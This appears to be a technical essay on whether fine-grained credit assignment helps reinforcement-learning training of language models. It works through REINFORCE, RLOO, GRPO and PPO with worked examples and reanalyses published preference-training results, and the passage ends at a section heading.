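# Does Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Matter for Pretrained Language Models?

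## How a language model learns from one score per response

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, attribute the difficulty to the delay between an action and its effect on the reward. That effect is mixed with the effects of the actions before and after it.

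A language model writes a response of hundreds or thousands of words, a grader gives the whole response one score, and the training algorithm must use that score to change how the model chooses each word. The rule that takes the least computation is uniform credit, which treats all the words alike. Fine-grained credit assigns different amounts of credit to different parts of the same response.

Classical reinforcement learning mostly relies on a learned estimator of how well things are going at each moment. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that methods without such an estimator have become the default for training language models. They explain that sampling many responses to the same prompt is easy, and that the estimator is typically a full-sized language model that doubles the memory needed. These reasons are practical,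 and they leave open whether finer credit would produce a better model.

### The model, the response and the score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3). Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to raise the probability of each token that came next in a very large body of text. A shorter stage of supervised fine-tuning on example responses usually follows. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model already writes fluent and often correct answers.

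In the language of reinforcement learning this model is a policy, $\pi_\theta$: a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. To produce a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the model emits a token that marks the end. The probability of a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

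$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. One complete response sampled this way is a rollout.

The score usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The standard method models the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The other source is an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with the known one or runs generated code against tests. It typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A reward model can give a slightly better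 essay a slightly higher score, but it approximates human judgment imperfectly. A checker is more reliable about the answer but evaluates nothing else, so a bad argument that ends in a lucky guess gets full credit. Both sources provide an outcome reward, which is a single number given after the last token.

### State, value and advantage on a small example

Suppose a weak model has to compute 47 × 6. The table shows two of its responses and, at each point, the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. The numbers are invented, but the layout follows a figure in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) that shows a real response with the estimated chance of success after each step.

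| Point reached | Right response | Chance of success | Wrong response | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | | 0.25 | | 0.25 |
| After line 1 | 40 × 6 + 7 × 6 | 0.75 | 40 × 6 + 7 × 6 | 0.75 |
| After line 2 | 240 + 42 | 0.95 | 240 + 48 | 0.05 |
| After line 3 | 282 | 1 | 288 | 0 |

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition to the next state only appends that token, so it is deterministic. The return from a given point is the sum of rewards from there to the end. Most language-model training does not discount later rewards, and an outcome reward is given only at the end, so the return from every point in a response equals the final score.

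The value $V(s_t)$ is the expected return if the current policy completes the response from state $s_t$. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is exactly the chance of success in the table. Writing $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for the expected return once the policy has also taken action $a_t$, the advantage is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action at the same point. Because transitions are deterministic, the advantage of any token before the last is the change in value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. For the last token, the final reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$.

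To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat each line as one action whose advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages. Splitting 47 into 40 and 7 raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, an advantage of +0.50. In the right response, the second line raises it by another 0.20 and the third by 0.05. In the wrong response, the slip in the second line lowers it by 0.70 and the third line lowers it by the last 0.05. The advantages add up to 0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for the wrong one. True advantages always add up in this way to the final reward minus the value of the bare prompt. Fine-grained credit assignment aims to recover how that total is divided among the actions, which uniform credit ignores.

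A reward of 1 is much more informative if the model nearly always fails on that prompt than if it nearly always succeeds. A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward to compare it with how well the model usually does on the prompt. This reduces the noise in training without changing the expected gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

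REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy-gradient method. It samples a response, scores it and moves the parameters along

$$(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is above the baseline $b$, and in the opposite direction if it is below. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, every token gets the same credit, $\hat A_t = R(x,y) - b$. This uniform credit is crude but unbiased. The baseline may be a running average of past rewards, one of the options in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), or it may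 vary with the prompt, as in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025).

Several responses to the same prompt supply a better baseline at no extra cost beyond the sampling, an observation that Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) put into their title, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples $G$ responses and compares each with the average of the others:

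$$\hat A_{i,t} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Every token $t$ of response $i$ receives this number. The average of the other rewards is an unbiased estimate of the value of the prompt, which is the state before any token is generated. RLOO does not estimate the value of the states inside the response.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical language model. It measures each response against the mean of its whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

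$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean hardly differs from what RLOO does, since RLOO's advantage equals the mean-centred reward times $G/(G-1)$. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives rare successes great weight. A correct response receives an advantage of 1.73 when one response in four is correct, and 7.94 when one in 64 is. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, both methods give every token an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

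### PPO, the critic and λ

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games, and it later became the standard algorithm for RLHF. In its usual form, PPO gives each token its own advantage, which requires a second network, the critic $V_\phi$, to predict a value at every position. Developers commonly start the critic from a copy of the fine-tuned model or the reward model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the observed returns, or a blend of those returns with the critic's own earlier predictions.

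Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula from the 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, turns these predictions into advantages. It starts from the change in predicted value at each position, plus any reward $r_t$ that arrives there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The value after the final token is defined as zero, and the discount factor in the general formula is 1 here. The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so the advantage is the immediate change in the critic's prediction. This estimate has little noise, but the critic's errors bias the gradient. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. This estimate is noisier, but it is unbiased however poor the critic is.

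The next table shows all four methods applied to the multiplication example. It assumes a group of four responses with one success, a running-average baseline of 0.40 for REINFORCE, and a perfect critic for PPO, which is a generous assumption.

| Method | Right response: lines 1, 2, 3 | Wrong response: lines 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | +0.60, +0.60, +0.60 | −0.40, −0.40, −0.40 |
| RLOO | +1.00, +1.00, +1.00 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
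| GRPO | +1.73, +1.73, +1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | +0.75, +0.25, +0.05 | −0.25, −0.75, −0.05 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | +0.50, +0.20, +0.05 | +0.50, −0.70, −0.05 |

Both responses begin with the same line, which is a good step. Only PPO with $\lambda = 0$ rewards it both times. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets +0.75 in one response and −0.25 in the other. The model succeeds three times in four from that point, so the expected value is +0.50, the true advantage, but it takes many samples for the average to get close to that.

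PPO's other component limits the size of each update. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and meanwhile the policy drifts away from the version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the responses. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ measure the drift for one token. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

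where clip confines the ratio to the stated range and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more likely, pushing it further gains nothing, and the mirror image holds for a token with a negative advantage. GRPO uses the same clipped objective with its own advantage in place of PPO's, and it averages over the tokens of each response, so a single token in a long response weighs less than one in a short response. Clipping can also silence some tokens and not others. "Uniform" describes the advantage in GRPO, then, and not the exact size of every token's push.

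### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

All four methods usually carry a further term that keeps the policy near a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model from which training began. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial in preference training, because optimising a reward model without it degrades the coherence of the text. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

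where the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\beta$ sets the price of distance.

The methods apply the KL penalty in different places, which affects how credit is assigned. For REINFORCE and RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the score of the whole response, which leaves credit uniform. PPO for language models applies the penalty to each token, with $r_t = -\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}))$, and adds the outcome reward at the last token. Returns then vary along the response for a reason unrelated to which tokens contributed to the score. GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the training objective to keep the advantage calculation simple, according to *DeepSeekMath*.

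PPO with a reward model uses four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). GRPO and RLOO drop the critic, and an automatic checker can replace the reward model.

### The grains of credit

An algorithm can also compute one advantage per step or per turn, which are units between a single token and a whole response. A step is a meaningful stretch of reasoning, such as a line of a derivation. Turns exist only when the model acts as an agent. Each turn is one complete message or tool call, followed by a reply from a web page, a program or a person. The reply becomes part of the state, but the policy did not choose it and it may be unpredictable, so transitions are no longer deterministic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language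 models, describes the agent's problem as doubly hierarchical, because the algorithm must identify which turn mattered and then which tokens within it.

Response length varies widely between tasks. Zhang puts a typical response in early preference training at about 500 tokens, while hard competition mathematics takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents often take 10 to 100 turns and use over 100,000 tokens. Runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and a uniform method would still compute a single number for each run.

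The same algorithm can assign credit at different levels of detail. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Detailed credit can still be wrong, because a critic outputs a number for every token even when those numbers don't distinguish promising lines of reasoning from hopeless ones.

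### What it would mean for finer credit to matter

Finer credit could matter in at least five ways. It could raise final performance, the level a model reaches when training stops improving it. It could let a model reach the same performance with fewer samples, or with less compute (hardware time and memory). It could make training more stable, with fewer collapsed runs and less sensitivity to settings. It could also improve generalisation, so that a model with a given accuracy on its training problems does better on new ones.

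A training method can look better by one measure than by another. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues scored their video-game runs both by the average reward over all of training, which favours fast learning, and by the average over the last 100 episodes, which favours the final result. Sample counts and compute differ most in methods like VinePPO, which estimates the value of a partial response by having the model finish it several times. The model isn't trained on those extra completions, so the method may look more efficient when measured by training responses than by generated tokens.

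Suppose we keep the pretrained model, the prompts and the source of the outcome reward fixed, and replace the single advantage per response with separate advantages for turns, steps or tokens. The question is how much each of the five quantities changes, and whether the change justifies the added work of making the finer estimate. Comparing PPO with RLOO answers this only in part, because they also differ in their use of a critic, their clipping and their handling of the KL penalty. Kazemnejad and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, since they keep PPO's settings and change only how they compute the advantage. But both methods they compare use fine-grained credit, so the comparison isolates the effect of the estimate's accuracy.

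## What finer credit changes in the gradient

In the multiplication example, exact advantages gave the opening line +0.50 in both responses, while RLOO gave it +1.00 in one and −0.33 in the other. Averaged over many responses, the two kinds of credit still produce the same gradient, as long as the current policy generated the responses and the reward is undiscounted and arrives only at the end. They differ in noise, meaning how far the gradient from a limited batch is from that average.

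### Why the expected gradients agree

Consider the token at position $t$. Uniform credit contributes $(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where the baseline $b$ depends only on the prompt. The reward $R$ depends on everything the policy writes afterwards. But if we hold the state and the token fixed and average over all the continuations, the average reward is $Q(s_t, a_t)$ by definition. On average, then, uniform credit weights the token's gradient by $Q(s_t, a_t) - b$, and exact credit weights it by $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$. The two weights differ by $V(s_t) - b$, which is the same number whichever token comes next. For any such number $c(s_t)$,

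$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, c(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = c(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = c(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to 1, so equal credit for all of them cancels out. This holds at every position, and therefore for the whole response.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to token rewards that nobody can observe. Suppose that each token has a true reward $r_t$, and that the response's score is their discounted sum, $R = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$. The paper's Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem shows that the score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the hidden token rewards would give. A token can only affect rewards from its own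 position onwards. The score also includes earlier rewards, but the state $s_t$ already determines those, so they cancel in expectation like any other $c(s_t)$.

The theorem assumes that the score is the sum of the rewards that matter. If a checker looks only at the final answer but the developer also wants every step to be valid, the theorem gives no reason to expect training on the answer to produce valid steps. The theorem also concerns averages, and He et al. count an algorithm as capable of "token-level modeling" if its gradient is unbiased, however noisy. Their title is stronger than their remarks, in which they expect PPO to have smoother gradients than GRPO or RLOO because promising and hopeless partial responses need very different baselines.

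In practice, GRPO departs from the expected gradient because it divides by the standard deviation, averages over tokens, clips, and reuses older responses, not because it assigns uniform credit. Including a response's own reward in the group mean only reduces the gradient's length, by 12.5 per cent for a group of eight.

### A biased advantage with an unbiased gradient

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call GRPO's identical credit for every token a "fundamental credit assignment failure". As a description of one response this is fair, since filler words in a successful answer earn as much as the step that solved the problem. They also argue that GRPO becomes biased over many turns. If a reward $r_h$ can arrive at each turn $h$, they calculate that GRPO's advantage at turn $h$ is wrong on average by

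$$\mathrm{Bias}_h = \sum_{h'=1}^{h-1} r_{h'} + V(s_h) - V(s_0)$$

This error is the reward already collected, plus the gap between the value of the current state and the value of the prompt. The calculation is right, but every term in it depends only on the state $s_h$, not on the action the policy takes next. The error therefore biases the advantage but cancels from the expected gradient. Earlier in the same paper, Mishra and colleagues prove the identity that makes it cancel and use it to justify baselines.

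The multiplication example shows this. After the first line, the chance of success is 0.75. Suppose the model can continue only with 240 + 42, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, or with 240 + 48, which succeeds 5 per cent of the time. To give an overall chance of 0.75, it must choose the correct line with probability 7/9. The exact advantages of the two lines are +0.20 and −0.70. With the prompt's value of 0.25 as the baseline, their average credit is +0.70 and −0.20, both 0.50 too high. The gap between the lines is 0.90 in either case, so if one parameter sets their log-odds, the expected gradient is also the same, $\tfrac{7}{9} \times \tfrac{2}{9} \times 0.90 \approx 0.16$.

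This example has only one turn, although Mishra and colleagues describe GRPO as exact for single-turn generation. Values change within a single response just as they do between turns, so by their definition GRPO is biased in both settings. *RTPO* (2026), which proposes a turn-level method for agents, similarly describes a "cross-state bias" that can exceed a turn's true advantage. This bias is a good reason not to treat a response's advantage as an estimate of any one turn's advantage, but it doesn't make the expected gradient wrong.

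A poor baseline adds variance. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models for social dialogue. They find that, under the usual approximations, a group baseline adds a variance term proportional to $(V(s) - b)^2$, weighted by the squared size of the gradient at each turn. The term is zero if all the dialogues have the same value at a given turn. It grows as they diverge, for example when the fifth turn is a negotiation in one dialogue and an attempt to repair a quarrel in another.

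When $\lambda$ is below 1, a critic's errors bias the gradient, and *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) points out that every learned critic has errors in practice. Uniform credit therefore carries less risk of bias than the usual form of fine-grained credit.

### Ten choices, one of which matters

The noise added by uniform credit depends on how many irrelevant choices a response contains and how uncertain the model is about them. Suppose a response consists of ten independent two-way choices, only one of which decides the reward. The model takes the rewarded option half the time, earning 1, and otherwise earns 0. Each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of its first option. If $p$ is the probability of that option, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ when the model takes the first option and $-p$ when it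 takes the second.

With a baseline of 0.5, every choice in a response gets credit of +0.5 or −0.5. On the decisive choice, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5$ after a success and $-0.5 \times -0.5$ after a failure, so it is always 0.25. On an idle choice, the credit is independent of the option taken, so the gradient averages zero, with a variance of $0.25\,p(1-p)$.

If the nine idle choices are also at $p = 0.5$, their variances sum to 0.5625. Dividing by the squared signal of 0.0625 gives a noise ratio of 9. If the model is nearly certain about them, at $p = 0.99$, the ratio falls to about 0.36. With 9,999 idle choices at $p = 0.99$, it is about 396. With exact advantages, the ratio is zero in all three cases, because an idle choice never changes the chance of success and so its advantage is zero.

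Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, call this ratio the noise scale, $\nu$, and show what it means for training. With a batch of $B$ responses and an unbiased estimator, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the ten-choice example and its longer version, that gives:

| Idle choices | Noise ratio | 16 responses | 256 responses | 4,096 responses |
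|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 at p = 0.5 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 9 at p = 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9,999 at p = 0.99 | 396 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

A biased estimator has a ceiling below 1, however large the batch. If uniform credit is noisy and a critic is biased, methods with a critic should do better at small batch sizes and lose that advantage as batches grow. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on simulated control tasks. When they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. GRPO outperformed a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic from 1,024 responses per update, and matched a version that relied on it lightly from 256. PPO's critic also received the reference answer and a solution, which gave PPO some help.

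Episode length mattered, as the example suggests. On a pendulum task, GRPO led at every batch size when episodes lasted 5 steps, but when they lasted 200 steps it caught up only at 65,536 episodes per update. On a harder 200-step task with a simulated running robot, PPO that relied lightly on the critic still led at that batch size. Wei and colleagues also prove that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to episode length if the reward stays between 0 and 1, the average squared gradient at each step stays within a fixed limit, and the true gradient doesn't shrink.

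The example leaves out parameter sharing. In a language model, all tokens' gradients update the same weights, so noise from an idle token can disturb weights that a decisive token depends on. Noise from different tokens can also add up or cancel. Sharing has a benefit too, because a useful step that recurs in many responses updates much the same weights each time. Real choices also aren't independent, and most answers depend on several of them. The ratios above therefore aren't predictions for real training.

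The effect of confidence carries over to a full vocabulary. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure the squared gradient at the model's output as $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the token written and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the token it wrote. Its average over the tokens the model might have written is $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, which equals $2p(1-p)$ for a two-way choice.

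### Baselines, advantages, rewards and weights

Papers on finer credit often treat four different changes as one. All four can assign different numbers to tokens in the same response, but they don't have the same effect on the expected gradient.

| Change | What the algorithm does | Effect on the expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Better baseline | Subtracts a more suitable number, independent of the next token, from the same final reward | None |
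| Per-state advantage | Also replaces the final reward with an estimate of Q | None if the estimate is right on average, otherwise a bias |
| Intermediate reward | Adds a new score for a step or turn | Usually changes it, because the policy now maximises a different total |
| Token weights | Multiplies each token's credit by a weight | Usually changes it, because some choices now count for more than their effect on the reward |

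Even a perfect baseline can't remove all the noise. Suppose PPO has a perfect critic and $\lambda = 1$ in the ten-choice example. Once the model has made the decisive choice, the value equals the final reward, so every later idle choice gets zero credit. Before the decisive choice, the value is still 0.5, so idle choices get +0.5 or −0.5, as they do under uniform credit. If the decisive choice comes last, a perfect critic is no better than uniform credit. Removing the rest of the noise requires an estimate of $Q$ that averages over possible futures. Tucker and colleagues measured this noise from the future on a simulated humanoid robot and found that, with plain returns, it dominated the action noise left after subtracting a state baseline.

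Li and colleagues give tokens different advantages without judging which tokens helped. Each position has its own baseline, an average of the group's rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger accumulated gradients up to that point. With this baseline, groups of four responses matched the performance of groups of 32, and the method used over 65 per cent fewer tokens. A gain from token-level advantages therefore does not by itself show that the algorithm has found the tokens that earned the reward.

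SocialRL combines a critic with intermediate rewards. A reward model scores each utterance on six dimensions, including progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person. These scores have a weight of 0.3 in the total reward, and the final outcome has a weight of 1. Wang et al. report that goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the base models, but this gain reflects both the new scores and the finer credit. Step scores can also be used without finer credit. He et al. point out that adding them into one number for the whole response gives the same expected gradient as assigning them step by step.

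Token weights in general bias the gradient estimate, because they rescale each token's contribution to the expected gradient. A baseline doesn't, because the term it adds averages to zero. If two choices matter equally and one gets twice the weight, the update points in the wrong direction however many responses the batch contains. *ARCA* (2026) accurately describes token weights as redistributing credit without changing the reward signal. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights tokens by entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token, and states that this preserves unbiasedness, which in general is incorrect.

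A biased update can still be useful if it removes enough noise and weights the right tokens. Lin and colleagues initially give less weight to high-entropy tokens, because the rewards in their tool-use tasks depend on tool names and parameters, which the model writes with little uncertainty. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the weight of high-entropy tokens only in failed responses, on the grounds that uncertain choices in a successful response deserve full credit.

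In the ten-choice example with idle choices at $p = 0.99$, weights inversely proportional to entropy raise the noise ratio from 0.36 to about 55, while weights proportional to entropy lower it to about 0.002. The proportional weights do better here because the decisive choice is the uncertain one. If it were one of the near-certain choices, the inverse weights would be better.

### Where finer credit gets its information

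An outcome reward contains very little information to divide among the tokens. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) makes this argument in a study of LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. Supervised learning gives a target for every token, so the information per episode grows with the number of tokens. A policy gradient learns only from the advantage, which provides a roughly constant amount per episode, about one bit for a pass or a fail. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. As expected, training only this add-on worked as well as training all the weights.

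In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent by training only 13 parameters with GRPO. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83 per cent.

The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, notes that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most the entropy of the pass rate. This limit is highest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

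Splitting a response's score among its 10,000 tokens adds no information. If exactly one token is decisive, and each is equally likely to be it, finding it takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, so finding the token takes at least 14 scores, whatever formula is used to split them.

A model may still learn well from uniform credit. Morris and colleagues argue that features correlated with reward accumulate over repeated samples, while the others cancel. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that the few bits concern the task itself, whereas most of what a model learns from next-token prediction has little to do with it. But the information argument implies that an algorithm with better credit for a single response must get information from somewhere else.

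A method can get more scores by generating more text, as VinePPO does with its extra completions. The algorithm from He et al. generates extra text at selected positions and interpolates the scores between them.

A critic learns from earlier episodes, so it needs no extra completions, but it helps only if what it learned from other prompts and responses generalises to the current state. Tucker and colleagues found that learned value functions left far more noise than exact ones on their robot tasks. They concluded that better value estimates would reduce noise much more than a more elaborate baseline would.

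A teacher can supply information that the outcome reward does not contain. The teacher may be a stronger model, or the same model given a reference solution or the finished attempt. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares the most information each kind of feedback can carry: one bit for a binary reward, 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10, and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. The last figure measures the capacity of the text, so it would be the same for irrelevant advice of the same length.

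A baseline that uses hindsight must also avoid information that depends on the current token. A reference solution is safe because it exists before the model writes anything. The rest of the model's response depends on the current token, so a baseline that uses it no longer cancels out of the expected gradient.

Entropy takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes its token probabilities anyway. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses entropy to decide how much "time" each token counts for, and gives as one reason that entropy requires neither knowledge of the rest of the response nor additional supervision. Because it uses neither, entropy contains no evidence about the reward. A model can be undecided between two synonyms and nearly certain of a wrong step, so weighting by entropy works only to the extent that the tokens the model is uncertain about are also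 the important ones in the task.

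## Preference training: REINFORCE against PPO

The claim that language models can be trained without token-level credit comes mainly from *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024). *Back to Basics* argues that PPO's token-by-token critic is unnecessary when the reward model scores only complete responses, and that REINFORCE can instead treat the whole response as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues expected this to work because appending a token has a fully predictable effect, and because a fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens.

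### The experiments in *Back to Basics*

Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise and 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) has 112,000 pairs of assistant replies. The researchers trained the open model Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Meta's Llama-7B on HH only. They limited the context to 512 tokens when they trained the starting models and the reward models, so the texts were short.

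In each setting, all the reinforcement learning methods optimised the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with a reference, which was the dataset's summary for TL;DR and the reply people preferred for HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Credit | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
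| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Uniform | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | Uniform | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | Uniform | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla PG | Per token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Per token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but the two methods differ in much more than how finely they assign credit. Comparing REINFORCE with "Vanilla PG" (vanilla policy gradient), which is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, comes closest to isolating that difference. Vanilla PG keeps the critic, which gives each token its own baseline, while REINFORCE uses a single moving average.

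REINFORCE's win rates were higher than PPO's by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each difference is roughly 2 points, even ignoring variation between training runs, so none of the three is clearly distinguishable from zero. RLOO's results also suggest noise. On HH with Pythia, it did 3.9 points better with two responses per prompt than with four, whereas four did better in the other two settings.

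The critic uses the prompt and every token so far, while a moving average uses neither, so a good critic should have produced a much less noisy gradient. A tie therefore means that either noise was not holding these models back or the critic learned too little to reduce it. The win rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also provide no evidence about exact token advantages, which a critic does not supply at $\lambda = 1$.

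### Where PPO's deficit came from

We can split the gap between PPO and RLOO into three steps, using the same win rates.

| Change | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to Vanilla PG: set λ to 1 and remove clipping | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Vanilla PG to REINFORCE: remove the critic | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO: sample four responses per prompt | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |

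On HH with Llama, nearly two-thirds of the gap lies between two methods that both give each token its own advantage. Removing the critic accounts for at most about a tenth of the gap in every setting. The last step, from REINFORCE to RLOO, improves the baseline for the prompt but also adds data. Over the same number of training steps, RLOO with four responses per prompt generates twice as many responses as RLOO with two, and presumably four times as many as REINFORCE.

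PPO's outputs on HH with Llama also suggest that something went wrong in that run. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for Vanilla PG, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model wrote only that this can cause soreness or injury, in a single sentence. The RLOO model also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful reply, so such short answers were at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and used the lower one for every method. PPO might have done better with a rate between the two or below both.

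Clipping probably did not cause PPO's deficit. It affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. A likelier cause is PPO's reliance on its critic. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on HH with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward during training rose with each increase in $\lambda$. They concluded that in preference training, reducing noise is not worth the added bias. Their results support that conclusion for the critic they used, but a more accurate critic would introduce less bias, so the best $\lambda$ could be lower.

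### Comparisons with better-tuned PPO

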